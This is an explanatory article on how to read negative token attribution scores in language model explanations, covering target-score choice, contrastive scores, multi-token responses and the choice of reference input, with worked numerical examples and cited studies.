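# How to read negative token attribution scores in language model explanations

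## What a token attribution score is

A token attribution score is a number that expresses how much one token in a language model's input mattered for the model's output. Tokens are the units of text that the model reads and writes, each a word or part of a word. Software that computes the scores usually shows them as coloured highlighting over the prompt or as a row of bars, one per token. Many scores are negative and many are close to zero, and it is not obvious from the display what either means.

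### From tokens to probabilities

A language model first splits text into tokens. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, by Mindful Modeler, uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which becomes eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two and the question mark counts as one. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its *embedding*, a list of numbers (often thousands) learned in training. Layer by layer, the model updates the list at each position with information from earlier positions, then uses the list at the last position to predict the next token.

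The model also has an output list for every token in its vocabulary, the same length as the final list. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get the token's *logit*, its raw score as a candidate for the next position. If the final list were (1, 2) and the output list for "French" were (1.5, 0.25), the logit of "French" would be 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

Logits can take any value, so the model converts them into *probabilities* by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total over the vocabulary. For example, if a vocabulary had only three tokens, "French", "Italian" and "the", with logits 2, 1 and 0, the powers would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their total 11.11, and the probabilities 67%, 24% and 9%. Real vocabularies are far larger (GPT-5's has about 200,000 tokens), but the arithmetic is the same. Because of the division, each token's probability depends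 on the logits of all the tokens. If something in the prompt raises the logit of "Italian" from 1 to 2, the probability of "French" falls from 67% to 47%, although its own logit has not changed.

Most explanations use the *log-probability*, the natural logarithm of the probability, measured in nats. It is never above zero, and a drop of 0.69 nats halves the probability. In the Krusty Krab example, the most likely next token is "No", with a log-probability of −1.018, or a probability of about 36%. Log-probabilities are convenient for longer responses because you can add those of the individual tokens to get the log-probability of the whole response. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 80% and 25%, each given the ones before it, have log-probabilities of −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39. These add up to −2.30, which corresponds to a probability of 10% for the response.

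### Sharing out one number

At each step of a response, a language model outputs a distribution over its vocabulary. An explanation has to pick a single number from this output, called the *target score*. It may be the logit of one token, its log-probability, or the summed log-probability of a full response, which *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses. The *LLM Attribution Classes* documentation for Captum, an open-source attribution library, lists log-probability as the default and probability as the alternative. The choice of target can affect the sign of an attribution score, since the same input token can make one candidate output token more likely and another less likely.

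The explanation also needs a *reference* to compare with the real input. The reference, which much of the literature calls the baseline, is the input with the explained tokens removed or replaced. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces every explained token with the special token that normally marks the end of a text and leaves the rest of the prompt and the response unchanged. It runs the model on both versions, measures the difference in log-probability, and divides that difference among the explained tokens. Using another reference would change the difference and sometimes the signs of the scores.

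A small example with invented numbers shows the bookkeeping. The prompt is "Anna moved from Rome to Paris and now speaks", and the target score is the log-probability of "French" as the next token. The explanation covers three tokens: "Anna", "Rome" and "Paris". Suppose the model gives "French" a probability of 60% on the real prompt and 4% when a filler token stands in for all three names. The log-probabilities are −0.51 and −3.22, so there are 2.71 nats to share out. A method might return these scores:

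| Token | Score (nats) | Same score as a factor on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | +3.40 | about × 30 |
| Rome | −0.70 | about × 0.5 |
| Anna | +0.01 | about × 1.01 |
| Sum | +2.71 | about × 15 |

The scores add up to the target score on the real input minus the target score on the reference, a property called *additivity*. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) lists three other names for it: completeness, summation to delta and, in game theory, efficiency. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, each score also corresponds to a multiplying factor, as when a factor of 15 raises 4% to 60%. Scores can also be added across tokens. "Rome" and "Paris" together have +2.70, and Liang and colleagues add token scores to get scores for names, sentences and passages.

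Additivity fixes the total of the scores but not how that total is split among the tokens. Scores of +2.00 for "Paris", +0.70 for "Rome" and +0.01 for "Anna" also sum to 2.71, but here "Rome" counts in favour of "French". A score of −0.70 for "Rome" also can't mean that deleting "Rome" alone would double the probability of "French", which is already 60%. A method could have reached −0.70 by averaging the 1.2-nat drop that "Rome" causes when "Paris" is missing with the 0.2-nat drop it causes when "Paris" is present. The sign of a single score therefore depends on the method's rule for splitting the total, and different methods use different rules.

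Some methods also produce scores that don't add up to the total. Integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from the reference to the real input, is additive in theory for smooth functions. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested this on a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of many sub-networks. Over 60 questions, the median gap between the summed scores and the measured difference was 56% of that difference with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 steps and 47% with 200. When Nguyen froze the routing, the gap at 200 steps shrank to 17%. The same code was accurate to better than one part in 100,000 on a linear model, so the error came mostly from the model's abrupt switches between sub-networks. Before adding scores up or reading one as a percentage of the total, it helps to compare their sum with the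 measured difference.

The scores in the table are *signed*, meaning they can be positive or negative. *Unsigned* scores give only a size. A token enters the model as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the slope of the target score at that embedding is also a list. Whether a method gives signed or unsigned scores often depends on how it reduces a list to one number. Suppose an embedding has two entries, which differ from the reference by 0.5 and −1, and the slopes there are 2 and 1.5. Multiplying each difference by its slope and adding the results gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, a signed score. Taking the length of the slope list gives √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5, which can never be negative. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses a length of this kind as its score for a target logit.

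You can't recover the direction of a token's effect from an unsigned score. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page, gives an example where the prompt is "The cat sat on the mat" and the predicted next token is "because". "Cat" scores 0.35 and "mat" 0.40, the two largest values, but these scores don't show whether either word made "because" more or less likely. Ancona and colleagues left plain saliency maps out of their comparison because these maps take the absolute value of the slope, which removes the sign.

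### Contribution and sensitivity

Even a signed score can be read in two ways. It can describe *contribution*, meaning whether the token raised or lowered the target score compared with its absence, or *sensitivity*, meaning whether the target score would rise or fall if the token changed slightly. In a linear model where absence means an input of zero, an input's contribution is its sensitivity multiplied by its value, so the two have opposite signs when that value is negative.

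Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, use the model f = x₁ − x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where the output is 2. Compared with a reference where both inputs and the output are 0, each input contributes +1 (1 × 1 for x₁ and (−1) × (−1) for x₂). But the slope for x₂ is −1, so raising x₂ from −1 to −0.9 lowers the output from 2 to 1.9. A chart of slopes would show x₂ as negative, a chart of contributions would show it as positive, and both would be correct. In a linear model, an input's slope and contribution have opposite signs whenever the input is below its reference value, because the contribution is the slope times the input minus its reference value.

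Sensitivities and contributions can differ in size as well as sign. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts total capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. An extra dollar in the second investment adds nearly ten times as much to the total as an extra dollar in the first, yet the first accounts for $105,000 of the $115,000 total and the second for only $10,000. Sensitivities are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, while contributions explain the current total. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the units differ too, since a sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input and a contribution is an amount of output.

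The same distinction applies to scores of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although raising the input from a reference of 0 to 2 accounts for the entire change in output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the reverse case. In a linear model of an image, a black pixel has the value 0, so it contributes nothing, however large its coefficient.

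The disagreement also shows up in trained networks. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard test case in chaos theory, and compared explanation methods on 500 states of it. The correlation between plain slopes and the methods that in effect multiply slopes by the input was between −0.08 and 0.02, but it rose to as much as 0.35 when they took absolute values. Most of the disagreement was therefore about sign. The algebra behind it is the same for a language model, but their network has only three inputs, so these figures don't estimate the correlation for a model with thousands of tokens.

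Sensitivity is harder to picture for text than for investments because a word like "Rome" can't be changed slightly. A small step away from its embedding leads to a list of numbers that belongs to no token. The slope also has a separate sign for each number in the embedding, so the token gets a single sign only after someone chooses a direction to move in. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) warns that visualisations have used negative slopes to show negative contributions, a practice with no formal justification that its authors know of.

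### Who reads the scores, and how

Developers use attribution scores to trace errors. In Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, which uses Meta's Llama 2, the prompt gives four labelled reviews as examples, then asks whether a favourable film review is positive or negative. All four examples received negative scores, meaning they made the correct label, "Positive", less likely. A developer could replace the examples and measure again.

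Earlier words of a response nearly always help to predict the next one, so small scores on a source document don't show that it had no influence. Nguyen describes a developer who investigates an invented fact in a summary by computing scores over the document and the part of the summary already written. Most of the weight falls on the summary's own preceding words, and the developer concludes that the document had nothing to do with the invented fact. In Nguyen's measurements on 120 short questions, the model's own output accounted for 29% of the total absolute score and the question for 25%. When Nguyen excluded the generated words from scoring, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed.

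A safety researcher may use attribution scores to find the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful response, and other auditors check whether a model relies on a person's demographic details when it should not. End users see the result without the method. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that users cannot tell whether an answer comes from the document they supplied or from what the model learned in training. Highlighted tokens are meant to show them which.

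All these readers tend to interpret the scores in the same way. According to the Mindful Modeler post, a positive Shapley value, one common type of score, means that the token's presence increased the log-probability of the output relative to the reference, and a negative value means that it decreased it relative to the same reference. Liang and colleagues call positive scores support and negative scores opposition, again relative to their chosen reference. Displays tend to omit the reference. Captum's text display shades tokens green above zero and red below, with a legend that lists only "Negative", "Neutral" and "Positive". According to *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), people often also assume that changing a high-scoring token would alter the model's behaviour more than changing a low-scoring one.

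In the everyday reading, a positive score means the token counts for the output, a negative score means it counts against it, and a score near zero means it is irrelevant. In the prompt about Anna, "Paris" counts for "French", "Rome" counts against it, and the name hardly matters. The everyday reading works well enough there because the target score, the reference and the rule for splitting the difference were all specified. Nguyen argues that a score has no fixed meaning until someone specifies such choices. Researchers also have not agreed on what negative scores mean. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) treats it as an open question whether a negative score marks information that contradicts the predicted class or information that is relevant to it, so it tests leaving negative scores as they are, setting them to zero, and dropping the minus sign.

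## Choosing the output that the scores explain

Changing the target score can reverse the sign of a token's attribution score, even when the model, the prompt and the reference stay the same.

### Logits, log-probabilities and differences

Suppose a model has only two candidates for the next token, A and B, both with a logit of 2, so that each has a probability of 50%. Adding one token to the prompt raises A's logit to 3 and B's to 5, and A's probability falls to e³ / (e³ + e⁵), or 12%. The leave-one-out score of the added token is the target score with the token minus the target score without it:

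| Target score | Without the token | With the token | Score of the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| Log-probability of A | −0.69 | −2.13 | −1.43 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A's logit rose, but B's rose more, so A became less likely. Anyone who read the +1 as support for A would get the direction wrong.

The first row can mislead because logits have no natural zero. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax turns that amount into a common factor that cancels. If the added token had raised the logits of both A and B from 2 to 5, it would have scored +3 on A's logit and zero on the other three targets. A token that raises every candidate's logit therefore looks supportive when scored on one logit alone. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution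 Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same point with two models that give identical probabilities around some input but differ by a shift in all their logits. The slopes of their logits can be very different even though the slopes of their probabilities agree.

The shift can be large. According to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), the raw logit of the target token in GPT-2 is around −100. Most of that is an arbitrary offset, and scores that add up to the logit have to include it. To remove the offset, the paper subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary or uses a logit difference. In the example, subtracting the average of A and B changes A from 0 to −1, which has the correct sign.

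Log-probability is the right target for the question "did this token make the output more or less likely?", but it has weaknesses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss them in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that overwrite a model's internal values and measure the change in output. One weakness is that log-probability barely changes once the model is nearly certain. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a rise of 9.22 in the output token's logit but adds only 0.01 nats of log-probability. An input token responsible for that whole rise would get a score near zero. The paper's remedy is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which rises by the full 9.22.

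A token's log-probability can also rise because the logits of competing tokens fall. If A's logit stays at 2 while B's drops from 2 to 0, A's probability rises from 50% to 88%, a log-probability gain of 0.57 nats, but the score for A's logit is zero. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces logits back to a model's internal parts, notes that stopping at the logit can miss suppressive mechanisms.

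Probability is the natural target for a reader who cares about percentage points, but how much it changes depends heavily on its starting value. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 point or by 40. Leave-one-out scores on probability and log-probability always have the same sign, since one rises whenever the other does. The signs can differ for methods that average over several comparisons. Suppose an output has a probability of 1% with neither of two tokens, 10% with X alone, 80% with Y alone and 60% with both. Adding X first raises the probability by 9 points and the log-probability by 2.30 nats. Adding X after Y lowers them by 20 points and 0.29 nats. X's Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is −5.5 points on probability and +1.01 nats on log-probability.

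The difference between two logits suits the question "why A rather than B?" It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, so shifting all the logits equally doesn't change it. It also cancels any effect that is the same for both candidates. In "Anna moved from Rome to Paris and now speaks", the word "speaks" presumably raises the log-probability of "French" a lot, by taking probability away from words that aren't languages. But it should raise "Italian" about as much, so its score on "French" minus "Italian" would be close to zero. The score on the log-probability of "French" helps explain why the model named a language, and the score on the difference helps explain why it named French rather than Italian.

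When targets disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, though they recommend computing several targets. They also warn that the difference can rise because the second candidate's score fell. Any change that damages the model pushes its probabilities closer to equal, which lowers a candidate that started high. Checking the two log-probabilities separately helps show whether a positive difference is support for A.

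The practical effect of this choice is less clear than the arithmetic. Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens of 120 short questions by integrated gradients, changing only the target. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. Some of this may be numerical error, since integrated gradients missed the measured difference by a wide margin on the same model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also suggests that the choice matters, using a different method. It overwrote internal values in GPT-2 XL at each token of a sentence's subject. With noise added to the prompt, the last subject token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones by probability but 0.77 times by logit difference, so which position mattered more depended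 on the target.

### Two classes, and two meanings of "negative"

Many prompts ask a model to choose between two labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for a film review. If the target is the difference between the two logits, explaining "Negative" instead of "Positive" reverses the subtraction. Every leave-one-out score, Shapley value and gradient × input score then changes sign and keeps its size, so a reader who assumes the wrong label will interpret every score backwards.

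The scores for A and B mirror each other only when the target is the difference. With separate log-probabilities, the added token in the first example scores −1.43 for A and +0.57 for B. With separate logits, it scores +1 and +3, so it appears to support both. Averaging can also make a token appear to support both outcomes when the targets are log-probabilities. Token X above scores +1.01 for the output and +0.30 for getting anything else.

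A negative score is also easy to confuse with negative sentiment. For the review "not bad", let the target be the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative". Suppose the target is +1 for the full review, −1 when only "not" remains and −3 when only "bad" remains. The leave-one-out score of "bad" is 1 − (−1) = +2, and that of "not" is 1 − (−3) = +4. Both words sound unfavourable but have positive scores, because each makes "Positive" more likely in this review. If the target were the logit of "Negative" minus the logit of "Positive", the scores would be −2 for "bad" and −4 for "not".

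Software often explains the label the model predicted, which makes scores hard to compare across inputs. Suppose the word "awful" lowers the difference, "Positive" minus "Negative", by 2 in each of two reviews, and the model labels the first review positive (for other reasons) and the second negative. Explaining the predicted label gives "awful" −2 in the first review and +2 in the second, for an average of zero. Explaining "Positive" throughout gives −2 both times. The predicted label is the sensible target for explaining why a particular review got its label. The target should be a fixed label when scores are averaged or when a colour should mean the same thing on every page.

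### Contrastive scores

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so it rarely has a natural second class, and the user has to choose one. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) calls the token to explain the *target* and the alternative the *foil*, and adapts three existing methods to score the difference between them. Below, q_t and q_f are the model's outputs (for example the logits) for the target and foil, x_i is the embedding of input token i, ∇ is the gradient with respect to that embedding, ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and x_¬i is the input with token i zeroed out.

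| Method | Plain score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇q_t‖₁ | ‖∇(q_t − q_f)‖₁ |
| Gradient × input | ∇q_t · x_i | ∇(q_t − q_f) · x_i |
| Erasure | q_t(x) − q_t(x_¬i) | [q_t(x) − q_t(x_¬i)] − [q_f(x) − q_f(x_¬i)] |

Suppose a token's embedding is (1, −1), the target's slopes are (2, 1) and the foil's are (1, 3). Gradient × input gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the target and 1 − 3 = −2 for the foil, so the contrastive score is 1 − (−2) = 3. Swapping target and foil gives −3. The contrastive gradient norm is the sum of the absolute entries of the difference in slopes, (1, −2), which is 3 either way. This score is unsigned, so it doesn't show which of the two the token favours.

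Yin and Neubig's main illustration is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Plain gradient × input usually gives the most weight to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That token matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit too. The word identified as favouring "barking" is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

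"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" tests the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, with only one sentence grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". We know in advance that "teenagers" determines the correct word, so a good explanation of "themselves" over "herself" should rank "teenagers" highly. Across eleven types of sentence, contrastive scores from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two older models, matched the known evidence better overall than non-contrastive scores did.

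On GPT-2, plain erasure gave the deciding word a negative average score in seven of the eleven types, as if the word counted against the correct continuation. Contrastive erasure gave it a positive average score in all eleven. For pronouns that must agree in gender, the average was −0.350 with plain erasure and +0.603 with contrastive erasure. On GPT-Neo, plain erasure gave a negative average in only one type. The large offset in GPT-2's logits is a plausible cause of the difference, because removing a token can shift the offset, which a contrastive score cancels, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

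Contrastive scores did not always do better than plain ones. When the deciding word came directly before the prediction, as in "this mouse" against "this mice", plain gradient × input on GPT-2 nearly always ranked it first. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank, so 1 is perfect) was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the contrastive version. With an adjective in between, as in "those lucky guys", the plain version fell to 0.35 and the contrastive version scored 0.48. The plain method probably did well in the first case and badly in the second because it tends to favour the preceding token.

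Choosing a contrastive target doesn't make methods agree, either. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) repeated the grammatical tests with a method that tracks what each token's internal representation adds to or subtracts from a logit. A token's contrastive score is its effect on the target's logit minus its effect on the foil's. In a sentence where the model had to choose "has" over "have" to agree with "report", their method identified "report". Contrastive gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure all failed to identify it and disagreed with one another.

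The order of subtraction also determines which sign a token should have when the model is working properly. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies failures of the Qwen3 models by subtracting the logit of the correct token from the logit of the wrong one, so a positive score means support for the mistake. One prompt asks for a travel itinerary without commas, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model writes a comma where " and" would have been correct. The word "commas" in the instruction does not get a negative score in that model, but it gets a clearly negative one in the 4-billion-parameter model, which means the instruction is pushing the larger model away from the comma, as it should.

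Real failures seldom have an obvious foil. Tan and colleagues had four language models propose the first token where a response went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative that put the response back on a correct path when substituted. They also required a logit difference above 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, met these conditions, so the results describe the cleaner cases. Even among those, a substantial share of the mathematics errors stayed unexplained. In most of the other cases, the input scores alone showed a pattern the researchers could interpret.

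### Responses of many tokens

For a whole response, the usual target is the summed log-probability of its tokens. Liang and colleagues use it to give each prompt token one signed score that combines its effects at every position of the response. A single score of this kind can hide effects that point in opposite directions. Suppose the response to the prompt about Anna is "French and Italian", and a method returns these invented scores in nats:

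| Prompt token | On "French" | On "and" | On "Italian" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | +2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | +1.5 |
| Rome | −0.7 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

"Rome" halves the probability of the first word and more than doubles that of the last. These effects nearly cancel when summed, so a display of the sums would leave "Rome" almost blank.

Keeping the columns separate avoids this. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores every generated token against all the tokens before it and stores the results in a table. It then averages blocks of the table to get scores for sentences, so entries with opposite signs can cancel again. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, object that separate scores per output token are harder to interpret, because each part of the input has many scores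 and the user has to pick an output token. A workable compromise is to show the sum and let the user select a phrase of the response to see the scores for that phrase alone.

Their own target is the average log-probability per response token. Dividing by a given response's length changes the size of each score but not its sign, so the +0.2 for "Rome" becomes +0.07. Averages are easier to compare between long and short responses, while sums correspond directly to the probability of the whole response. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) instead averages the attributions of each generated token's logit, which brings back the problem of the missing zero at every step.

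Many commercial models return only text, with no probabilities. For these, Monteiro Paes and colleagues remove part of the input, generate a new response and measure how similar it is to the original, for example by the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings. If the model repeats its original response when given the full input, the similarity is 1, the maximum, so removing part of the input can't increase it. Leave-one-out scores based on this similarity are therefore zero or positive for every part of the input, and the absence of negative scores doesn't indicate whether any passage worked against the response.

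Generated tokens raise a further difficulty because each is an output when the model writes it and an input for every later token. Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes scores should state an "attribution contract" with five parts: the model score, what stays fixed, the output being explained, the process that generated it, and which tokens are eligible to receive scores. The paper's example is the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and the response "Le chien est noir." If the target is "noir" and all earlier tokens are eligible, much of the weight goes to "Le chien est". If only the prompt is eligible, much of it goes to "black". Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for reading the first result as an answer about the prompt, as the developer who traced the invented fact did.

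Holding the earlier words fixed means keeping them in the model's input at their real values in both the reference and the actual run. They therefore get a score of exactly zero, and the scores of the prompt tokens add up to what the prompt contributes given those words. These scores leave out the prompt's influence through the earlier words. Suppose "Paris" leads the model to write "French", and "French" then makes "croissants" likely later in the sentence. With "French" fixed, "Paris" gets no credit at "croissants" for the help that passed through "French". Summing over the whole response includes the first step of this influence, the effect of "Paris" on "French".

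Anyone who removes prompt tokens to check scores for a whole response should measure the log-probability of the original response again, as Nguyen recommends. If the model writes a new response instead, the output being explained changes, so the test no longer checks the original scores.

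## Choosing what each token is compared with

An attribution score compares the real input with a reference in which some tokens are absent. Because a language model can't process an empty position, whoever computes the scores has to either delete those tokens and close the gap or replace them with something else. Different references can produce different explanations for the same prediction, as the AWS documentation page *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* warns, and can even change the sign of a score.

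### How the reference changes the sign

Suppose a model multiplies a token's value by 2, and the value is 1. The token's score is 2 × (1 − 0) = +2 with a reference value of 0, and 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 with a reference value of 3. Both scores are correct for the same model and input.

The sign of a word's score can also depend on what the word is compared with. Suppose the target score is the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative", and it is 2 for the review "The food was acceptable", 0 with a blank in place of "acceptable", and 6 with "excellent" there. Then "acceptable" scores +2 against the blank and −4 against "excellent", because it raised the target score compared with no verdict on the food, but by less than strong praise would have.

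*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from sentiment classifiers. In reviews classified as negative, the word "bit" softened "disappointing". Replacing "bit" with a padding token didn't reveal that it counted against the negative label, but comparing it with words likely to appear in the same place, such as "very", gave it a negative score.

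If the target score is higher on the reference than on the real input, an additive method's token scores must sum to a negative number. Suppose a classifier gives the label "Negative" a probability of 70% when every word of a review is blank and 60% on the real review. It still predicts "Negative", but the scores on that label's log-probability must sum to ln 0.60 − ln 0.70 = −0.15 nats. Any additive method will therefore give at least one word a negative score. This is not an error in the method, because the real review makes "Negative" slightly less likely than the blank one does.

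*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends checking that the reference has a score near zero, so that the attributions describe the input alone. The meaning of a near-zero score depends on the target. If the target is a probability, the model gives the output almost no chance on the reference, as intended. If it is a log-probability, the model is already almost certain of the output on the reference. For a logit difference, a score of zero means the two candidates are tied on the reference, so the sign of the total attribution shows which one the model favours on the real input.

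### Forms of absence

Each way of making a token absent answers a slightly different question.

| What happens to the token | Question the score answers |
|---|---|
| Deletion | What if the writer had left this out? |
| A padding or end-of-text token replaces it | What if a filler stood here? |
| A mask token replaces it | What if there were a word here, but an unknown one? |
| A zero or average embedding replaces it | What if this position held a neutral list of numbers? |
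| Likely alternatives replace it | What if one of the usual words stood here? |
| Later tokens can't attend to it | What if nothing could draw on this token directly? |

Deleting a token moves every later token one position earlier. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, point out that a token's embedding often depends on its position, so deleting one token can change the embeddings of later ones. Deletion can also leave a different word behind. Some models split "Passage" into "Pass" and "age", and deleting the second token leaves "Pass". Deleting whole sentences or documents works better, because a person could plausibly have written the prompt without them.

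Fillers keep the positions fixed, but they aren't necessarily neutral. An end-of-text token marks the boundary between documents in training, so the model may process a row of them as a series of new documents. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* uses end-of-sequence tokens both to replace sentences and as the starting point for integrated gradients. *Jacobian Scopes* avoids them because they can act as *attention sinks*, tokens that draw a model's attention regardless of the text's content. It uses padding tokens instead, but this doesn't avoid the problem on Qwen models, which use the same token for padding and end of sequence. When it repeated a deletion test with padding instead of zeros, its methods kept their ranking against the alternatives on Llama and Qwen. Those methods produce unsigned scores, so the result doesn't show that signs stay the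 same when the filler changes.

A zero embedding is easy to produce but corresponds to no token. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that it isn't a valid text input but still recommends it, because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero can represent a word with no importance. *Jacobian Scopes* finds that attention sinks distort the gradients near the zero end of the integrated gradients path, and suggests that this probably contributes to the method's weaker results. An average embedding doesn't correspond to any token either. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that zero and average embeddings both feed the model artificial information, as a uniform grey dot does in an image.

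Replacing a token with a likely alternative produces more natural text than replacing it with a padding token. Kim and colleagues take the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with a probability of 97.9%. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 89.0%, which makes the comma look important, while replacing it with "a" lowers it only to 97.7%. Their method uses BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, to estimate how likely each candidate is, and averages the classifier's output with those likelihoods as weights. Across 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with the padding token. The method requires a second model, whose predictions affect every score, and one run of the classifier for each candidate above a likelihood threshold.

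Cutting attention to a passage leaves the text unchanged. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes the passage's entries from the attention calculation and rescales the remaining weights to total 1. If three passages have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. If the cut applies only to the token being predicted, information from the passage can still reach it through other tokens that attended to the passage.

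### Inputs that never occurred in training

The main objection to most of these references is that nothing like them appeared in training, so a change in the target score may reflect the model's reaction to strange input more than the loss of the token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* says that using a mask token avoids this problem, as when "He is a green hand" becomes "He is a [mask] hand". This is plausible for models like BERT, which learn by filling in masks, but less so for models that only learn to predict the next token.

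Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured the problem on Gemma-2b, a small model of that year. They took 200 film-review sentences and removed the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest. An altered sentence counted as unfamiliar if the model found it less likely than 99% of the originals. These are the percentages of unfamiliar sentences for the instruction-tuned version, with tokens chosen by three different methods:

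| Form of removal | Gradient norm | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Attention cut | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Fluent rewriting by GPT-J | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |

The mask token did almost as badly as the unknown-word token. Deletion did better, but its results varied widely with the tokens chosen. Only rewriting by another language model kept most sentences familiar regardless of the method used to choose the tokens. For a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned to classify the reviews, no form of removal made more than 2.3% of the sentences unfamiliar. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute this to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to the style of its input.

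An unlikely sentence doesn't necessarily produce a distorted answer. Sridhar and colleagues measure the distortion directly by comparing how often a model predicts each label on intact inputs and on inputs with parts removed. They call a systematic shift *missingness bias*. In their main illustration, a classifier of brain scans shifts towards "healthy" when irrelevant regions are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. The bias grows as more of the input is removed. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, replacing words with a placeholder string.

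A bias of this kind can turn a score negative. Suppose the filler raises the log-probability of "healthy" by 0.3 nats, whichever word it replaces. Every leave-one-out score on "healthy" is then 0.3 too low, so a word with no effect scores −0.3 and a word that really adds 0.2 scores −0.1. If nearly all the words in a prompt have similar small negative scores, the filler is a likely cause.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias with a small linear adjustment to the model's output logits, trained so that predictions on damaged inputs match those on intact ones. This often worked as well as retraining the whole model, but the scores then describe the adjusted model, and users may be talking to the original. Changing the removal method was less reliable. Dropping words or using average values gave inconsistent results, and a decision-tree model's built-in support for missing values sometimes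 made the bias worse.

### A mask token with a learned meaning

Another solution is to train the model on text with missing tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion language model*, which learns to restore tokens hidden behind a mask token, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. The researchers hid a random share of the tokens in each block of training text, anywhere from none to all. Masked text is therefore ordinary input for this model, and the mask token comes to mean "no information at this position".

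To score a prompt token, they apply integrated gradients with the mask token's embedding as the reference. A positive score means the token raised the output's logit compared with an unknown token in its place. They argue that models trained only on next-token prediction have no equivalent reference, because those models never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding tokens as missing input.

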